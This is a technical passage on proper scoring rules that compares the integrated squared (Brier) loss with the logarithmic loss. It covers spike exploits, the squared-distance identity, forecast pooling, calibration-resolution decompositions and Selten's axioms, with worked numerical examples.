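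A forecaster can still gain by reporting a narrow spike, even though it increases the squared norm. Suppose the outcome equals the value a with probability m and otherwise follows a smooth density. The forecaster spreads probability m evenly over an interval of width w around a, and uses the smooth density for the rest. The spike has height m/w, so it adds about m²/w to the squared norm. It also lowers the loss by 2m/w when the outcome is exactly a, which happens with probability m, so the average reduction is 2m²/w. On balance, the spike lowers the expected loss by about m²/w, while the other terms stay bounded. By making w smaller, she can make her expected loss as low as she likes.

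The logarithmic loss has the same weakness in a milder form. When the outcome is a, the loss is about −ln(m/w), which contributes −m ln(m/w) to the expected loss. The table compares the two contributions for m = 0.2.

| Width of spike w | Integrated squared loss | Logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4 | −0.60 |
| 0.001 | −40 | −1.06 |
| 0.000001 | −40,000 | −2.44 |

Making the spike a thousand times narrower multiplies the gain by a thousand under the integrated squared loss but adds only 1.38 under the logarithmic loss.

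The integrated squared loss, however, penalizes a misplaced spike much more heavily than the logarithmic loss does. If the forecaster gives the spike probability c when the value occurs with probability m, the spike changes the expected integrated squared loss by about (c² − 2cm)/w. This lowers the expected loss only if c is less than 2m, and lowers it most when c = m. A spike on a value that never recurs raises the loss by about c²/w, which is very large when w is small. Under the logarithmic loss, the same mistake does harm only by taking probability away from other values. A forecaster who does not know which values repeat can therefore scatter small spikes over many candidates at little risk under the logarithmic loss. Under the integrated squared loss she needs a fair idea of how often each value occurs, but she can usually get one by counting repeats in past data.

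This happened with the logarithmic score in the Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty Challenge, a competition that tested whether machine-learning methods could produce good probabilistic predictions in regression and classification. The organisers, Quiñonero-Candela, Rasmussen, Sinz and colleagues, describe in *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty Challenge* (2006) how they scored the entries with both traditional losses for point predictions and losses for predicted distributions. Gneiting and Raftery report that the problem emerged during the challenge, at a PASCAL research network workshop in Southampton in April 2005. When observations are discrete and forecasts are densities on the real line, the logarithmic score encourages forecasters to place artificially high densities on the values that the target can take. Switching to the integrated squared loss would have made the problem worse, because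 the gain from a well-placed spike grows much faster under that loss.

Forecasters can exploit rounding in the same way even when the underlying quantity is continuous. Suppose a standard normal quantity is recorded to the nearest 0.1. A forecaster who spreads each recorded value's probability evenly over its interval of 0.1 has an expected loss of about −0.28. If she squeezes the same probabilities into intervals of 0.01 around the recorded values, her expected loss falls to about −2.8, only because the data were rounded. Her expected logarithmic loss also falls, by ln 10, or about 2.3.

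Scoring the probabilities of the recorded values instead of a density removes this loophole. Metaculus does this for its discrete questions. Gneiting and Raftery also recommend restricting the outcomes to the possible target values, or scoring cumulative probabilities.

Binning also needs care. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024), a contest to forecast deaths in armed conflict, had data with many zeros. The organisers judged that estimating a density from each forecast's samples would make the logarithmic score unstable, so they sorted the samples into bins. To avoid bins with zero probability, they brought each forecast to 1,000 samples and added one more to every bin. With 11 bins, a forecast can give at most 1,001/1,011 of its probability to one bin. The organisers acknowledge that the result is no longer a proper score. The added samples pull every forecast slightly towards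 uniform, so a forecaster who believes a bin has a 50% chance would generally do best to give it about 50.45%. The class version of the integrated squared loss would not need the added samples, because a bin with zero probability adds only a finite amount to the loss.

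## Why the expected loss is a squared distance

The integrated squared loss is computed from a forecast and a single outcome, but its expected value depends on how far the forecast is from the distribution that produces the outcomes.

### The identity

Averaging L(p, y) = ‖p‖² − 2p(y) over outcomes leaves the squared norm unchanged, and for densities the average of p(Y) under q is ∫ p(x)q(x) dx. Adding and subtracting ‖q‖² then completes a square:

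E_q[L(p, Y)] = ‖p‖² − 2∫ p(x)q(x) dx

= ‖p‖² − 2∫ p(x)q(x) dx + ‖q‖² − ‖q‖²

= ‖p − q‖² − ‖q‖².

For classes, a sum replaces the integral. For densities, both p and q must be square-integrable, which guarantees that the integral of their product is finite.

The honest forecast, p = q, has an expected loss of −‖q‖². Subtracting this from the expected loss of p gives the excess loss, ‖p − q‖².

The expected loss is the squared distance ‖p − q‖² minus ‖q‖², so it is not itself a distance. For the honest forecast, it is negative, and it is lower when q is concentrated than when q is spread out. Gressmann and colleagues state the excess loss correctly in their Lemma 2.4, but the proof of their Proposition 2.5 gives the expected loss as ‖p − q‖² + ‖q‖², which has the wrong sign on the second term. For a fair coin, the honest forecast has an expected loss of −0.5, not 0.5. Their conclusion still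 holds because ‖q‖² does not depend on p, so it does not affect which forecast is best.

For classes, the identity also has a geometric reading. The Brier score is the squared distance from p to e, the list of ones and zeros that records the outcome, and the average of e under q is q itself. The mean squared distance from a fixed point to a random one is the squared distance to the random point's average plus the random point's own spread, so

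E_q[B(p, Y)] = ‖p − q‖² + (1 − ‖q‖²).

The second term is the part of the score that no forecaster can avoid without knowing more than q.

Suppose the forecast is p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the expectation is taken under q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The squared norm of p is 0.46 and the sum of the products p_j q_j is 0.30 + 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.41, so the expected loss is 0.46 − 2(0.41) = −0.36. The honest forecast, q, has an expected loss of −0.38. The difference is 0.02, which equals the squared distance between p and q, 0.1² + 0² + 0.1².

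Suppose the forecast density p is normal with mean 0 and the true density q is normal with mean 0.5, both with standard deviation 1. Each has a squared norm of about 0.2821, and the integral of their product is 0.2821 × exp(−0.5²/4), or about 0.2650. The expected loss is therefore about 0.2821 − 0.5300 = −0.2479 for p and −0.2821 for the honest forecast q. The difference is about 0.034, which equals the squared distance between p and q, 2 × (0.2821 − 0.2650).

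### Strict propriety, with and without features

Both losses are therefore strictly proper. A sum of squares is zero only if every term is zero, so for classes the excess loss is zero only when p = q. For densities, p and q could still differ at isolated points, but such differences don't change any probability.

Most forecasts depend on features, which are information about each case, such as a patient's age or today's air pressure. Write p_x and q_x for the forecast and the true distribution when the features are x. The identity holds for each x separately, so the excess loss over all cases is the average of ‖p_x − q_x‖². This average is zero only if the forecast is right for every x, except possibly on a set of x values with total probability zero. Gressmann and colleagues spell this step out because propriety is defined for a single distribution, whereas a prediction model must supply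 one for each case. Waghmare and Ziegel also give the converse, that a loss must be strictly proper if it singles out q_x in this way for every possible combination of features and outcomes.

A model that cannot use all the features does not reach an average squared distance of zero, but minimizing the loss still leads to the forecast nearest the true probabilities that the model can make. Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.2 on half the days and 0.6 on the other half, and the model must give the same forecast every day. Its best forecast is 0.4, which gives an average squared distance of 0.08, summed over rain and no rain.

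### The squared norm as a convex function

Squared distance belongs to a large family of excess losses that come from convex functions. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never goes below the graph, and strictly convex if the line is above the graph everywhere between the two points. The squared norm G(p) = ‖p‖² is strictly convex, and the expected loss of a forecaster who believes p and reports it honestly is −G(p).

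The tangent to G at p is the flat surface that touches the graph there. Its height at another distribution r is

G(p) + 2 Σ p_j (r_j − p_j) = 2 Σ p_j r_j − ‖p‖².

If r puts all its probability on class y, this is 2p(y) − ‖p‖², or −L(p, y). If r = q, it is minus the expected loss of p under q. The tangent at p therefore contains every loss the forecaster could incur by stating p. The Bregman divergence from q to p is the vertical gap between G and this tangent at q:

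G(q) − [2 Σ p_j q_j − ‖p‖²] = ‖q‖² − 2 Σ p_j q_j + ‖p‖² = ‖p − q‖².

With two classes, G can be drawn as a curve over the probability of "yes". Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, illustrate such a curve with an expert who believes the probability is 0.7 but reports 0.4. For the squared norm, the curve has height 0.52 and slope −0.4 at 0.4. The tangent at that point has height 0.28 at "yes" (probability 1) and 0.68 at "no" (probability 0), which are the expert's two possible losses with the sign reversed. At 0.7 the tangent has height 0.40 and the curve 0.58, so the false report raises the expected loss by 0.18. This equals 2 × 0.3², because the report is off by 0.3 for each of the two classes.

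The same construction yields a strictly proper loss from any strictly convex G. Conversely, every strictly proper loss comes from such a function, apart from some technical cases with infinite values. McCarthy and Leonard Savage established this for classes, and Gneiting and Raftery extended it to general outcomes. The logarithmic loss comes from G(p) = Σ p_j ln p_j, whose Bregman divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

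The squared norm has the same curvature everywhere, so its gap depends only on the difference between p and q. This also makes the excess loss symmetric, so stating p when q is true gives the same excess loss as stating q when p is true. With three or more classes, Σ w_j p_j², which gives each class its own weight, also has a symmetric Bregman divergence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) describes the squared norm as the only such function, up to rescaling, which is correct only for two classes.

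Of two forecasts, the one closer to q in squared distance always has the lower expected integrated squared loss. Some other distances have no proper scoring rule that ranks density forecasts this way. Gneiting and Raftery cite a 1985 result by Nau which implies that there is none for the integrated absolute difference from q, the largest difference, or the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the densities.

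### What outcomes can reveal

An evaluator who does not know q cannot compute ‖p − q‖². The mean loss on test data, cases that played no part in building the forecast, estimates the average of ‖p − q‖² − ‖q‖² and mixes the two terms together. For two forecasters, a and b, who face the same cases, the unknown ‖q‖² cancels:

E_q[L(a, Y)] − E_q[L(b, Y)] = ‖a − q‖² − ‖b − q‖².

The difference in mean loss is therefore an unbiased estimate of the difference between their average squared distances. Dawid, Musio and Ventura (2014), in *Minimum Scoring Rule Inference*, use the same cancellation to fit models. The term that involves only the truth does not depend on the model, so minimising the expected loss also minimises the distance to the truth, even if no setting of the model matches the truth exactly. Cross-validation for density estimates also relies on this cancellation.

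The estimate can be noisy. Suppose forecaster a states (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), forecaster b states the true distribution (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and the cases are independent. The loss of a minus that of b is −0.12 if class 1 occurs, 0.08 if class 2 occurs and 0.28 if class 3 occurs. This difference has mean 0.02 and standard deviation about 0.16, so the expected difference reaches twice the standard error of the average only after 244 cases. In any single case, a has the lower loss with probability one half, because class 1 occurs with that probability.

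Even unlimited data would not reveal either distance alone if each case has its own q. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.5 every day in a place where it rains on half the days. Every day might have a 50% chance of rain, or the morning's air pressure, which she never checks, might determine which days will be wet. Her expected loss is −0.5 either way, but her average squared distance from the true probabilities is 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. A rival who always states 0.7 has an expected loss of −0.42 in both cases, with average squared distances of 0.08 and 0.58. Their scores reveal only the difference between their distances, which is 0.08 in both cases.

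The evaluator can still put limits on the squared distance. For classes, 1 − ‖q‖² is never negative, so the expected Brier score is at least as large as the average squared distance. If a forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.1, the average squared distance from the truth is at most 0.1. A rival with a lower expected loss gives a lower limit. The forecaster's average squared distance must be at least the difference between the two expected losses, because the rival's own squared distance cannot be below zero. In the second version of the example, someone who reads the barometer would have a loss of −1, compared with −0.5 for the forecaster who always states 0.5, so that forecaster's average squared distance from the truth would be at least 0.5. Densities have no such upper limit, since ‖q‖² can be arbitrarily large.

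There is an exception when many outcomes come from the same q, as with repeated throws of one die. The share of pairs of outcomes that match then estimates ‖q‖², just as matching draws from a forecast estimate ‖p‖², so the distance can be estimated too. Outcomes of a continuous quantity do not match exactly, so the evaluator would have to count near matches, and the estimate would depend on how close two outcomes had to be to count.

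### Averaging forecasts

The algebra behind the identity also shows what happens when someone averages several forecasts. Let a_1, …, a_m be forecasts with weights w_1, …, w_m that add up to 1, and let ā be their weighted average. The term −2p(y) is linear in the forecast, so it is the same whether one averages the forecasts first or the losses. Only the squared norm makes a difference, and the weighted average of ‖a_i‖² exceeds ‖ā‖² by the weighted average of ‖a_i − ā‖². Hence, for every outcome y,

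L(ā, y) = Σ w_i L(a_i, y) − Σ w_i ‖a_i − ā‖².

The loss of the averaged forecast equals the average loss of the individual forecasts minus their mean squared distance from the averaged forecast. This holds for every outcome, not just in expectation.

Take (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) with equal weights. Each is at a squared distance of 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 from their average.

| | Loss if class 1 occurs | Loss if class 2 occurs |
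|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | −0.98 | 0.62 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Mean of the two losses | −0.74 | 0.06 |
| (0.7, 0.3), the averaged forecast | −0.82 | −0.02 |

In both columns, the averaged forecast's loss is 0.08 lower than the mean of the two forecasters' losses, but no lower than the better forecaster's loss. Averaging therefore protects against picking the worse forecaster, but may not do as well as picking the better one.

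The identity also separates two sources of error in a fitted model. Suppose the two forecasts come from the same method trained on two different samples, and the truth is (0.6, 0.4). Their squared distances from the truth are 0.18 and 0.02, which average 0.10. This average is the sum of the variance, 0.08, and the squared bias, 0.02. The variance is the mean squared distance of the forecasts from their average, and the squared bias is the squared distance from that average to the truth. Combining models trained on different samples reduces the variance but not the bias.

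Under the logarithmic loss, the averaged forecast's loss is again never greater than the mean of the individual losses, but the gain depends on the outcome. In the example, it is 0.04 if class 1 occurs and 0.29 if class 2 occurs. Neyman and Roughgarden show that the combined forecast that gives the same gain for every outcome depends on the scoring rule. For the quadratic rule, it is the ordinary average, known as linear pooling. For the logarithmic rule, it is logarithmic pooling, which takes the weighted geometric mean of the probabilities for each class and rescales the results to add up to 1. In the example, logarithmic pooling gives (0.75, 0.25), with a gain of 0.11 whichever class occurs.

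The pooled forecast gains the same amount for every outcome, and this is the largest gain that any forecast can guarantee. If some other forecast did at least as well for every outcome, it would do at least as well on average under the pooled distribution, and strict propriety rules that out. Neyman and Roughgarden describe an agent who must supply a forecast, hires several experts and pays each a weighted share of the score. By reporting the pooled forecast, the agent gets the largest profit it can guarantee whatever the outcome. In their example, three equally trusted weather models put the chance of a hurricane hitting Miami at 10%, 25% and 70%. Linear pooling gives 35%, and logarithmic pooling gives about 31%.

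If the weights are unknown, the agent can learn them. Neyman and Roughgarden show that, when the pooling method matches the scoring rule, the loss is a convex function of the weights, so the agent can approach good weights by adjusting them slightly after each outcome. For a bounded rule such as the quadratic score, the agent's total loss after T rounds exceeds that of the best fixed weights by at most a constant times √T.

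Experts can collect the guaranteed gain themselves by coordinating their forecasts. If an evaluator pays two forecasters by the quadratic rule and they believe 0.9 and 0.5, they can agree to both state 0.7. Their combined loss then falls by 0.16 whatever the outcome, and the evaluator no longer learns that they disagree. Propriety removes the incentive for one forecaster to misreport alone, but it does not prevent such an agreement.

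The ordinary average is not necessarily the best forecast under the integrated squared loss. Neyman gives the example of a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert has looked under the first bed and gives it a probability of 0.04%, splitting the rest equally between the other two. A second expert has looked under the second bed and gives it 0.04%, again splitting the rest equally. Linear pooling puts about 50% on the third bed, while logarithmic pooling puts 94.6% on it. If the monster is under the third bed, the logarithmic pool has the lower integrated squared loss, about −1.00 against −0.62. Linear pooling gives the best guaranteed improvement over a randomly chosen expert, but it does not combine what the experts know. Neyman notes that logarithmic pooling typically does better on real data, though simple averages often beat more elaborate methods, which tend to overfit.

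### Calibration, resolution and uncertainty

Although an evaluator cannot usually learn q for each case, a forecaster who repeats the same forecasts leaves a record that shows part of the squared distance. Group the occasions by the forecast p, and let c be the distribution of outcomes within a group. Let c̄ be the distribution of outcomes over all occasions. Within each group the identity applies with c in the place of q, so the mean loss is ‖p − c‖² − ‖c‖². The average of ‖c‖² over the groups is ‖c̄‖² plus the average of ‖c − c̄‖². Adding the Brier score's constant 1 gives

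mean Brier score = average of ‖p − c‖² − average of ‖c − c̄‖² + (1 − ‖c̄‖²).

The first term measures calibration and is zero if outcomes occur as often as the forecasts state. Meteorologists call it reliability, although a larger value means worse calibration. The second term, resolution, measures how well the forecasts separate occasions with different outcome frequencies. The third, uncertainty, is the score of a forecaster who always states the overall frequencies. Murphy published this split in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973).

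Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.8 on 50 days and 0.2 on another 50.

| Stated chance of rain | Days with rain | Mean Brier score | Score if she had stated the observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 30 of 50 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| 0.2 | 10 of 50 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| All days | 40 of 100 | 0.44 | 0.40 |

Her low forecasts are calibrated, but it rained on only 60% of the days to which she gave 80%. The calibration term is 0.04, the resolution 0.08 and the uncertainty 0.48, so her score is 0.04 − 0.08 + 0.48 = 0.44. Siegert shows in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* that the same terms are differences between scores. Replacing each forecast with the observed frequency of rain on the days she gave it improves her score from 0.44 to 0.40, and this difference of 0.04 is the calibration term. The constant forecast of 0.4 scores 0.48, and the difference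 between 0.48 and 0.40 is the resolution. No other relabelling of her forecasts would do better than 0.40, as *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) proves for proper losses in general.

Good calibration alone does not show much skill. The forecaster who always states 0.4 is perfectly calibrated on these days but has no resolution. A calibration term of zero also does not mean that p equals q, because the full squared distance is the calibration term plus the average of ‖c − q‖², the part due to information that the forecasts do not reflect. In the barometer example, the constant forecast of 0.5 is calibrated in both versions of the world, so the squared distance of 0.5 in the second version comes entirely from the ‖c − q‖² term.

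The terms also need care with real data, because few forecasts repeat exactly. If every forecast in an archive is unique, each group holds one occasion and its observed frequency is 0 or 1. The calibration term then equals the whole Brier score, and resolution equals uncertainty, however good the forecasts are. Small groups cause a milder version of this problem. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster states 0.5 on ten days, the expected calibration term for those days is 0.05 by chance alone. Evaluators usually pool similar forecasts into bins, but the three terms then describe the bin averages and need not add up to the score of the original forecasts. Siegert's score differences always add up, and they allow smoother recalibration methods, such as logistic regression.

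The resolution also depends on the choice of reference forecast. Siegert used the continuous ranked probability score to analyse forecasts of average European summer temperature for 1983 to 2009. The resolution was 0.079 degrees relative to the long-run distribution of temperatures. Temperatures had been rising, however, and the resolution was only 0.043 degrees relative to a simple forecast based on the previous summer.

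Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proves that every strictly proper loss for classes splits in the same way, with its own excess loss in place of squared distance. He calls the integrated squared loss the "proper linear score", a name that is easy to confuse with the improper linear loss.

Bröcker also works out when strictly proper losses must agree on a ranking. He calls one forecaster sufficient for another if adding suitable random noise to the first's forecasts would reproduce the statistical behaviour of the second's. If both are calibrated, the sufficient forecaster scores at least as well under every strictly proper loss. Without calibration, the sufficient forecaster's better information may not make up for badly stated probabilities. If neither forecaster is sufficient for the other, Bröcker expects the ranking to depend on the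 scoring rule.

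## How the quadratic and logarithmic scores weigh errors

The excess loss of a forecast is the squared distance ‖p − q‖² under the integrated squared loss and the Kullback-Leibler divergence under the logarithmic loss. The two can be almost equal when all the probabilities are moderate, but the divergence can be thousands of times larger when an event is rare.

### Absolute and relative errors

Let d_j = p_j − q_j be the error on class j. The squared distance is the sum of d_j². When each error is small compared with q_j, the logarithm is close to the first two terms of its series, so

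Σ q_j ln(q_j/p_j) = −Σ q_j ln(1 + d_j/q_j) ≈ −Σ d_j + ½ Σ d_j²/q_j.

The errors add up to zero because p and q each add up to 1, so only the last sum remains. Since d_j²/q_j is q_j times (d_j/q_j)², this is half the average squared relative error. The squared distance weighs an error of one percentage point the same wherever it falls, while the Kullback-Leibler divergence weighs it by its size relative to the true probability.

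For a yes-or-no event with true probability q and a forecast that is off by d, the excess loss is 2d² under the quadratic score and about d²/(2q(1 − q)) under the logarithmic score. The two are about equal at q = 0.5, but at q = 0.01 the logarithmic excess loss is about 25 times as large. Painsky and Wornell (2018), in *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss*, identify 1/(q(1 − q)) as the Fisher information, a measure of how much one observation reveals about the event's probability.

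In the next table the forecaster understates the chance of an event by about a tenth of a percentage point each time.

| True chance | Stated chance | Excess Brier score (millionths) | Excess logarithmic loss (millionths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.1% | 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 9.9% | 2.0 | 5.6 |
| 1% | 0.9% | 2.0 | 54 |
| 0.1% | 0.001% | 2.0 | 3,616 |

The forecaster in the last row says 1 in 100,000 when the true probability is 1 in 1,000. Under the Brier score, this error adds no more to her expected loss than saying 50% when the true probability is 50.1%, but under the logarithmic score it adds about 1,800 times as much as the 50% forecast does. The small-error formula would give only 490 millionths for this row, because an error of 99% of the true probability is no longer small. Neyman recommends the logarithmic score to anyone who cares about distinguishing very low probabilities from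 extremely low ones.

A small expected difference in score can still be detected with enough cases. In the last row, the expected difference in Brier score between this forecaster and one who states the truth reaches twice its standard error after about 16,000 cases. In the first row the expected difference is the same, but reaching that point takes 4 million cases because the outcomes of a near-even event are much noisier. With the logarithmic loss, it takes about 6,500 cases for the last row and also 4 million for the first. A large archive is therefore enough to detect the bad rare-event forecast under either rule, but a difference of two millionths will hardly affect a Brier score averaged with scores for other events.

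### Which decisions the errors affect

Whether absolute or relative errors matter more depends partly on how people use the forecasts. Suppose a user can pay c to protect herself against an event that would cost her 1, and does so whenever the forecast probability of the event exceeds c. If the true probability is q, going without protection costs her q on average. With a forecast of p, she makes the wrong choice only if c lies between p and q, and the mistake costs her the difference between q and c on average.

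If users' thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average loss from these mistakes is (p − q)²/2, a quarter of the excess Brier score. If each threshold c instead has weight 1/(c(1 − c)), the weighted total loss equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Gneiting and Raftery present the general result, due to the statistician Mark Schervish, that a proper score for a yes-or-no event corresponds to a weighting of such thresholds.

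Only 0.1% of evenly spread thresholds lie between 0.00001 and 0.001, so the bad rare-event forecast would change few users' decisions. It would not affect someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, but it might affect a dam operator if a failure would cost 10,000 times as much as the repair that prevents it. Her threshold is 0.0001, so a forecast of 0.00001 leads her to skip the repair, although at the true probability of 0.001 it would save ten times its cost on average. The logarithmic weighting gives the thresholds between 0.00001 and 0.0001 about as much weight as those between 0.0001 and 0.001.

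Neither weighting is likely to match a real group of users. The logarithmic weights add up to infinity, so they cannot be shares of any population. The quadratic score's even weighting is just as arbitrary where most decisions concern rare disasters. An evaluator who knows the users' thresholds could build a proper score that weights them accordingly. Jewson considers the opposite case, in which users do not yet know what decisions they will face.

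Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, argues that the Brier score gives the wrong answer for low probabilities. He takes an event with a true chance of 1 in 10 and compares forecasts of 0 and 1 in 4. The forecast of 0 is closer to the true chance, so it has the better expected Brier score, exceeding the minimum by 0.02 rather than 0.045. Jewson calls the zero forecast "a disaster" because it rules out an event that happens a tenth of the time, while the other forecast is merely inexact. A forecast of 0 also scores better than one of 1 in 400 when the true chance is 1 in 1,000. He concludes that meteorologists should stop using the Brier score.

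His argument appeals to intuition, as he acknowledges, and the intuition is strongest for a forecast of exactly zero. When the true chance is 10%, the logarithmic loss ranks a forecast of 25% above any forecast lower than about 2.3%, but below a forecast of 3%. It is much less obvious that 25% is better than 2% than that it is better than 0. The thresholds also give the Brier ranking some support. A forecast of 0 misleads users with thresholds below 10%, while a forecast of 25% misleads those with thresholds between 10% and 25%, which is a wider range.

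### What a good result under one score implies for the other

For classes, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is never smaller than the squared distance. This follows from Pinsker's inequality, which Sason and Verdú (2015), in *Upper Bounds on the Relative Entropy and Rényi Divergence*, state as a lower bound on the divergence:

Kullback-Leibler divergence ≥ ½ (Σ |d_j|)².

Since the errors sum to zero, the positive ones and the negative ones have the same total size, t. Then Σ |d_j| = 2t, and the right-hand side is 2t². If non-negative numbers add up to t, their squares add up to at most t². The positive and the negative errors therefore contribute at most t² each to the squared distance, so the squared distance is at most 2t².

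For p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the divergence is 0.047 and the squared distance is 0.02. The first row of the rare-event table shows that the divergence and the squared distance can be almost equal, so no larger multiple of the squared distance is a lower bound on the divergence in general.

A forecaster whose average excess logarithmic loss is 0.01 thus has an average squared distance of at most 0.01. For yes-or-no events, her root-mean-square error is then at most about 7 percentage points. Painsky and Wornell prove a similar bound, up to a constant that depends on the loss, for every two-class loss that is smooth, strictly proper and convex in the stated probability. They therefore call the logarithmic loss "universal". For the quadratic loss, their general method gives a bound half as strong as the one from Pinsker's inequality.

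There is no guarantee in the other direction. Sason and Verdú point out that two distributions can be arbitrarily close in total absolute difference and still have an arbitrarily large divergence. If an event has a true chance of 1 in 1,000 and the forecaster lowers her stated chance towards zero, her squared distance never exceeds two millionths, but her divergence grows without limit. A floor under the stated probabilities restores a bound. If p_min is the smallest probability in the forecast, then

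Kullback-Leibler divergence ≤ ‖p − q‖²/p_min.

If a forecaster never gives any outcome a probability below 1%, her excess logarithmic loss is at most 100 times her excess Brier score. This bound is often very loose. In the last row of the table, it is about 0.2, while the actual excess logarithmic loss is 0.0036.

Painsky and Wornell found a real case among 33,134 Australian rain forecasts from 28 to 30 April 2016. Rain, defined as more than 2 mm, fell on 9% of occasions. On the 0-to-1 scale the forecasts had a Brier score of 0.0676, better than the 0.082 of a constant 9% forecast. Their mean logarithmic loss was infinite, because it rained on several occasions when the forecast probability was zero. The weather service confirmed that it typically evaluated its forecasts internally by the quadratic loss and by whether they were above 35% when it rained and below 35% when it did not. Neither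 measure penalizes a forecast of zero especially heavily.

Painsky and Wornell adjusted the April forecasts with a logistic regression, choosing its two parameters to minimise the logarithmic loss on forecasts and outcomes from January 2016. The adjustment reduced the logarithmic loss from infinity to 0.234, compared with about 0.303 for a constant forecast of 9%, and left the Brier score almost unchanged at 0.0675. The original forecasts were useful apart from a few that assigned zero probability to events that occurred, which had made the logarithmic loss infinite.

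Despite these bounds, the two scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently, since the one with the lower excess logarithmic loss may have the higher Brier score. The bound from the logarithmic loss can also be loose. An excess of 0.0036 guarantees only that the squared distance is at most 0.0036, and in the rare-event example the squared distance is 1,800 times smaller than that.

The lower bound also fails for densities, because the squared distance depends on the unit of measurement. Two normal densities with standard deviation 1 and means 0.5 apart have a divergence of 0.125 and a squared distance of 0.034. Recording the same quantity in units ten times as large leaves the divergence at 0.125 but raises the squared distance to 0.34.

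### Selten's axioms

The economist Reinhard Selten argued for the quadratic score in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule* (1998). He wanted a way to compare theories that assign probabilities to what people will do in experiments, and he proposed four axioms:

- Symmetry: renumbering the classes does not change the score.
- Elongation invariance: adding a class to which the forecast gives zero probability does not change the score for the other classes.
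- Incentive compatibility: the score is strictly proper.
- Neutrality: stating p when q is true has the same excess loss as stating q when p is true.

Only the quadratic score and rescaled or shifted versions of it satisfy all four conditions. The logarithmic score satisfies the first three but not the fourth, neutrality, so the choice between the two depends on whether neutrality is required.

The algebra is short for a yes-or-no event. Let G be the convex function that generates the loss, written as a function of the probability of "yes". The excess loss of stating p when q is true is G(q) − G(p) − (q − p)G′(p). Setting this equal to the same expression with p and q exchanged gives

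2[G(q) − G(p)] = (q − p)[G′(p) + G′(q)].

Differentiating with respect to q and rearranging gives

G′(q) − G′(p) = (q − p)G″(q).

Differentiating with respect to p instead gives the same equation with G″(p) on the right. Hence G″(p) = G″(q) for any two probabilities p and q, so G″ is constant and G is quadratic. A symmetric excess loss for two events must therefore be a constant times (p − q)². Gneiting and Raftery credit this result to Savage (1971).

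With more classes, applying the same argument along every line between two distributions shows that the excess loss is a quadratic function of the errors. Symmetry requires every class to count equally, which rules out the sums Σ w_j d_j² with unequal weights. Elongation invariance requires the same scale for any number of classes, which rules out dividing the Brier score by the number of classes, K.

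Symmetry is not always desirable, because an evaluator may care more about errors on "severe storm" than on "light rain". Gneiting and Raftery also report Robert Winkler's argument that symmetric rules do not always reward forecasting skill appropriately. Elongation invariance is hard to object to, and a score without incentive compatibility would reward dishonest forecasts.

Selten defended neutrality as fairness between theories. If one of two theories is right, the penalty for the wrong one should depend on how different they are, not on which one is right. Otherwise, the score favours one theory before the experiment begins.

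He also criticized the logarithmic score as hypersensitive, because a theory that gives zero probability to an extremely unlikely event has an infinite expected loss, however accurate it is otherwise. He considered it insensitive as well, because if two theories both give zero probability to an event that then happens, both have infinite losses, even if one is nearly correct and the other is hopeless.

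Both objections mainly concern probabilities of exactly zero. If an event has a true chance of one in a million and a theory assigns it one in a trillion, the expected excess logarithmic loss is only about 0.000013. A theorist could therefore avoid infinite losses by reserving a small probability for slips by the subjects. But the size of this reserve may decide the comparison. If ten outcomes in 1,000 are slips, a theory that reserved one in a million for them loses 138 points because of them, while one that reserved 1% loses only 56, even if the theories are otherwise identical.

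### Is it worse to deny a possible event?

Neutrality makes the forecast and the true distribution interchangeable, although only the true distribution produces the data. For example, an event might have probability zero under one theory and 1% under another.

| Truth | Forecast | Excess Brier score | Excess logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 0.0002 | infinite |
| 0% | 1% | 0.0002 | 0.010 |

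Those who reject neutrality reply that treating a possible event as impossible is a worse mistake than treating an impossible event as possible. A single occurrence refutes a theory that assigns the event 0%, but no number of cases without the event can refute a theory that assigns it 1% as completely. Even 300 such cases in a row would have a 5% chance if that theory were right.

A theory that has been refuted can still have a better Brier score than one that has not. Suppose one theory says an event is impossible and another gives it a 1% chance. If the true chance is 1%, the event will occur exactly once in 300 cases about 15% of the time. The first theory's total Brier score is then 2.00 and the second's is 2.02, where lower is better. The forecast closer to the observed frequency gets the better score, and one in 300 is closer to zero than to 1%.

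This is a fault if the zero means that the event cannot happen, because the theory is then false and the Brier score still ranks it first. But the zero may be a simplification by someone who would admit that subjects occasionally press the wrong button, and in that case 0% was the better approximation to what happened. The second reading is reasonable in Selten's setting, because theories of strategic behaviour often predict that some choices will never occur. It is less reasonable for weather services or engineers, who state probabilities so that others can act on them.

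Machete adds that a forecaster who learns from data has little reason to state a probability of zero. He cites Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event as (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k occurrences in n trials. After 100 trials without an occurrence, the estimate is 1/102, and it never reaches zero.

The fairness argument also gives only modest support for neutrality, because the true theory already scores better in the long run under any strictly proper score. Neutrality only makes its expected margin the same whichever of the two theories is true, and with limited data the noise in the scores matters as much as the margin. Equal margins matter more to an experimenter who averages them over many experiments.

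### Equal and opposite errors

Neutrality concerns swapping the forecast and the truth, whereas Machete keeps the truth fixed and compares two forecasts that miss it by the same amount in opposite directions. Their squared distances are equal, so the Brier score rates them equally. For a yes-or-no event, he proves that the logarithmic score favours the forecast with higher entropy, the one closer to 50%, unless the true probability is 50%.

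| Forecast when the truth is 90% | Excess Brier score | Excess logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|
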